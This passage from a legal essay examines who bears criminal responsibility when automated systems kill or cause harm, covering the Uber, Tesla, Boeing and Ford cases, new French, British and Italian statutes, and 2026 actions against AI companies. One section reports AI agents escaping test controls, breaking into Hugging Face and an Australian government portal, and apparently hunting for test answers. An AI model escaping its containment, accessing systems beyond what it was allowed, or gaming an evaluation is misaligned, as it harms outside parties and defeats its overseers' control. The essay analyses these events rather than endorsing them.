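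The US National Transportation Safety Board also examined the software. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and restarted its prediction of her path each time. It could not recognise a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's braking system. They relied on the driver to brake, but the car did not sound an alert until a fifth of a second before it hit Herzberg.

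People at Uber had chosen the delay and the disabled brakes and knew how they worked. Neither had anything to do with machine learning. The company had also recently cut the crew of each car from two to one. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager on the project, had warned executives and lawyers by email that the cars were having accidents far too often.

Despite this, an Arizona prosecutor decided in March 2019, after a "very thorough review" of the evidence, that Uber was not criminally liable (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The prosecutor did not explain why. No engineer or executive faced charges, but in 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years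 of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

Vasquez bore some of the blame, because her job was to watch the road and she was not watching it. But investigators had warned for years that people stop paying attention when a machine does most of the work, so Uber could foresee her lapse as easily as she could foresee the software's failure. An engineer who relies on a person as a safeguard can fairly point to that person's duty only if the person was likely to carry it out.

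### Tesla's driver

Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla Model S was being steered by Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when the car left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, on 29 December 2019. The car ran a red light at about 74 miles an hour and hit a Honda, killing Gilberto Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Riad pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter, and in 2023 a court gave him two years' probation.

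A Tesla engineer testified that the sensors had registered a hand on the wheel. The car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights in 2019, so it had not malfunctioned. Tesla told drivers that they had to stay alert, which made Riad's guilt easy to establish. The prosecutors did not ask a court to decide whether the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's marketing encouraged drivers not to stay alert.

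In August 2025 a civil jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides in the Florida Keys, although the driver had admitted looking for his phone. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict shows that a jury can hold both a developer and a careless driver responsible for the same death, but a criminal conviction would have required stronger proof.

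### Boeing's pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each, a program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. Like the SM-70, MCAS responded to a fixed trigger and did not learn.

American prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, who had dealt with the regulator about pilot training. In November 2016 he learned in a simulator that MCAS operated at lower speeds than he had believed. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct what he had told them. Prosecutors charged him with defrauding Boeing's airline customers, not with causing deaths. His lawyers said that the engineers had withheld information from him and that the government needed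 a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

Boeing itself had avoided trial in January 2021 by agreeing to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The Justice Department decided in 2024 that the company had broken that agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. A judge rejected the plea deal. In November 2025 he dismissed the case at the government's request after a new agreement worth $1.1 billion, although he did not think dismissal served the public interest.

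After the first crash, the regulator estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes would follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came before the fix was ready. Under the leather-spray ruling, a German court would have asked each manager at Boeing what he had done to ground the planes, and the managers' best defence would have been the regulator's consent.

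In the Uber and Tesla cases, blame fell on the person nearest the machine. In Forkner's case, the people nearest the machine were the pilots, who had died. Like Vasquez and Riad, though, Forkner left a record of his own conduct that a jury could easily understand. Design decisions leave records too, but these are spread over many people and rarely contain anything as damaging as Forkner's message.

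Software engineers have gone to prison when they designed software to deceive. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, helped to write code that detected emissions tests and made diesel engines run cleaner during them. In 2017 an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He could not argue that the program's behaviour was unforeseeable, because it did what he and his colleagues intended.

### Laws that name the defendant in advance

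Some countries have made rules on criminal responsibility instead of leaving the question to the courts. France did so for automated cars in an ordinance of 14 April 2021, which took effect in September 2022. While the system is driving under the conditions the manufacturer has approved, the driver is not criminally responsible for how the car moves. The manufacturer is responsible instead for negligent deaths and injuries. The driver becomes responsible again if he takes the wheel, or if he fails to take over within the time allowed after the system signals him to.

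The French rule identifies the defendant, but prosecutors must still prove that the manufacturer was at fault. This is easier against a company, which can be convicted for ordinary carelessness, than against its staff. An individual who only indirectly caused a death can be convicted only if he deliberately broke a specific safety rule or exposed others to a grave danger he could not have been unaware of.

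Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company that gets the car approved becomes responsible for how it behaves on the road. It commits an offence if it gives false safety information or withholds safety information. Individuals can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to 14 years if someone dies in the kind of accident that the information concerned. Each company must nominate a person to answer for what it tells the authorities, and prosecutors can charge that person too. The government planned to have the system fully working in the second half of 2027.

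These offences would have suited the Boeing case. Prosecutors would have needed to show only that the company had misled the regulator about the danger, not which line of code killed someone or whether an engineer foresaw it. But these offences are least useful against a company that never discovered the danger, unless the regulator had required it to test for it. The Court of Appeal's ruling on Honey Rose has a similar limitation.

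Italy's Law 132 of 23 September 2025 gave the government twelve months to write new offences for people who intentionally or negligently fail to adopt safety measures when they produce, market or professionally use AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, public safety or the state, but, as with spring guns in England, nobody has to be hurt. The law also told the government to take account of how much control the accused actually had over the system. Italian courts cannot convict anyone of these offences until the government issues a decree creating them.

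### Agents that broke into other people's computers

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into outside computers. The best-known case happened in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over two and a half days. They had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face believed the agents were looking for the answers to the test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

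A person who did this would probably be guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". But *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at these companies told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not consider a charge under the present law. Even the provision on recklessly causing damage requires the defendant to have gained access intentionally.

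Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagreed. Kajunju argued that only the first company whose agents broke into a computer could say it had not known they might do so, and that after the third or fourth case a further break-in would be at least "knowing". This resembles the reasoning about the officer who keeps a faulty sentry in service. A company that runs thousands of hacking tests in an environment its agents can escape does not need to know which computer they will enter to act knowingly.

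The argument is stronger for German law than for American law. In Germany, conditional intent is enough for most intentional crimes, whereas the American statute requires a person to have intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A company that knows its agents sometimes escape has been reckless, but it is a stretch to call the escape the company's own intentional access. Kajunju's view also depends on dates, because the June incident would count against OpenAI only if someone responsible had known about it before the July tests.

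On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blamed poor security, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. If he can prove this, it will be strong evidence of dishonesty, but weaker evidence that the attack was foreseeable until he shows how many of the incidents happened before July.

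This is a civil case under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. Bonta wants court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. He can win without proving that any individual had a guilty mind. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the state was singling out one company for a problem every major laboratory had found, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but as a defence it concedes that the industry knew about the problem.

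Other actions over the July attack are also civil. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether it had broken consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In September another group of plaintiffs asked a court to stop the agents from hacking again, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that the company called the suit meritless.

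### Criminal investigations of chatbot makers

Prosecutors have opened criminal investigations over what chatbots tell or show people. On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced one into OpenAI over an April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when the campus would be busiest. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available online and had not encouraged any crime.

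Uthmeier said that if a person had given those answers, his prosecutors would charge them with murder. Under the legal theory described in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. But Florida requires the helper to intend the crime, and a chatbot has no intent that a court could recognise. On the facts made public, no one at OpenAI knew the gunman's plans the way the bookkeeper at Tesch's firm knew what the gas was for.

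Uthmeier's other remarks fit negligence better. He said he would find out "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". His office demanded OpenAI's internal policies on users who threaten others, its training materials for staff, and charts showing who held which job on three dates. It was looking for the sort of evidence that the Council's minutes provided in Berlin. Manslaughter by culpable negligence would be a more natural charge than murder, but prosecutors would have to show that a particular person's failure was gross and that a better safeguard would have stopped a man who could have looked up the same facts elsewhere.

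Another shooting, in which eight people died in British Columbia in February 2026, raises the harder question for OpenAI of whether failing to report a user can be a crime. NPR reports that OpenAI had banned the suspect's account months earlier, and that staff had considered alerting the police but the company decided against it. Someone who knows about a specific threat is in a different position from an engineer who knows only that some users will be violent. Even so, most legal systems do not punish a private company for failing to report a customer unless it has a duty to do so.

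Uthmeier is also pursuing a civil case alongside the criminal one. On 1 June, the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) announced a suit that also names Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. In the complaint, the office accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". Criminal law uses similar terms for a defendant's state of mind, but a court that accepted the accusation in this suit could only order Altman to pay, not send him to prison. At the end of September, Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) still described the criminal charges as only possible.

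Uthmeier also seems to doubt that existing law is enough. On 8 September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots "engage in crimes", according to Espy's *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (2026). Such a law would have to define what it means for a chatbot to engage in a crime, since almost every serious offence requires a guilty mind.

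Paris prosecutors are pursuing named individuals as well as companies. In February, police searched the offices of X, Elon Musk's social network. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) links the search partly to Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children produced by its chatbot, Grok. Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, the prosecutor's office asked investigating judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026) reports that Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, was still calling for that step against Musk in late August. Formal investigation is not a charge, and the case does not involve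 any deaths. It is relevant here because French prosecutors went directly to the company's leaders rather than stopping at the people who wrote the software.

### Developers and the SM-70 technicians

The Berlin court convicted the four technicians in 2004 because they knew the device's only purpose. Hardly any civilian AI has only a criminal purpose. A company that sold software made only to produce sexual images of children would be in the technicians' position. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot is more like a shopkeeper who sells screwdrivers.

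The evidence of what developers knew may be stronger than it was against the East German officers, who had one figure from shooting animals. AI companies test their systems constantly, record the failures and often publish them. A developer who has read that a model broke out of its enclosure in earlier tests knows more about its dangers than most of the people who worked on the SM-70 knew about any particular night at the fence. But the technicians knew what the device would do to anyone who touched the wire, while the developer knows only what the system sometimes does, and that difference usually separates intent from negligence.

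Developers differ most clearly from the technicians in their power to stop the system. The technicians could not have taken a single device off the fence without disobeying orders, but a company that runs an AI system on its own computers can switch it off for every user at once. If the company left the system running after the first serious injury, it would find that hard to justify to a court that had adopted the leather-spray ruling. A company that has published the model's weights, so that anyone can download and run the model, cannot recall the copies. A court would then have to judge the decision to publish, based on what the company knew at the time.

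An individual engineer rarely has this power. German courts expect an employee to do what his position allows, which normally means telling the people who can decide. Robbie Miller did this by email at Uber. Such an email protects the sender but puts its recipients at risk, because they can no longer say they were not warned. Companies may respond by discouraging such emails, which is one reason whistleblower protection laws matter to prosecutors as well as employees.

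### The company as defendant

If no single person did enough wrong to be convicted, prosecutors may prefer to charge the company. They cannot do this in Germany, where only human beings can commit crimes under the law. German courts and authorities can fine a company if its managers have committed an offence, up to €10 million for an intentional crime and €5 million for a negligent one, and can also take its profits from the offence. In 2018 Volkswagen paid €1 billion over its diesel engines, of which €5 million was a fine and the rest was profits.

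American law is much broader. Since 1909 the Supreme Court has allowed a company to be held guilty of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Ohm's comparison fails here because the law transfers both the act and the guilty mind from the employee to the company, and an AI agent has no guilty mind to transfer. Congress could pass a law that treats an agent's conduct as an employee's, but a company would then be guilty of crimes that nobody committed. That was also the objection to treating a weapon as a commander's subordinate.

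Under Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, prosecutors do not have to find one guilty person. They must show that the way an organisation managed its activities caused a death and fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it, and that senior management played a substantial part in the failure. This suits cases where hundreds of people have shaped a product. But courts have mostly used the Act against small and medium-sized firms, where it is easiest to see what the senior managers did.

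A company cannot go to prison, and its fine may be tiny compared with its income. In 2020 the California electricity company PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter for deaths in the 2018 Camp Fire, which its neglected equipment had started. It was fined about $3.5 million, the most the law allowed, and no individual faced charges.

American prosecutors have also tried a manufacturer for homicide over a product's design. In August 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, the car caught fire, and three teenage girls died. Ford had known from its own crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable. Indiana's new reckless homicide law had taken effect only on 1 July, years after the Pinto was designed, so the prosecutor could not rely on the design alone. He had to argue that Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars in the 41 days before the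 crash. Ford answered that it had already agreed to a recall and was carrying it out as fast as it could. The jury acquitted the company in March 1980.
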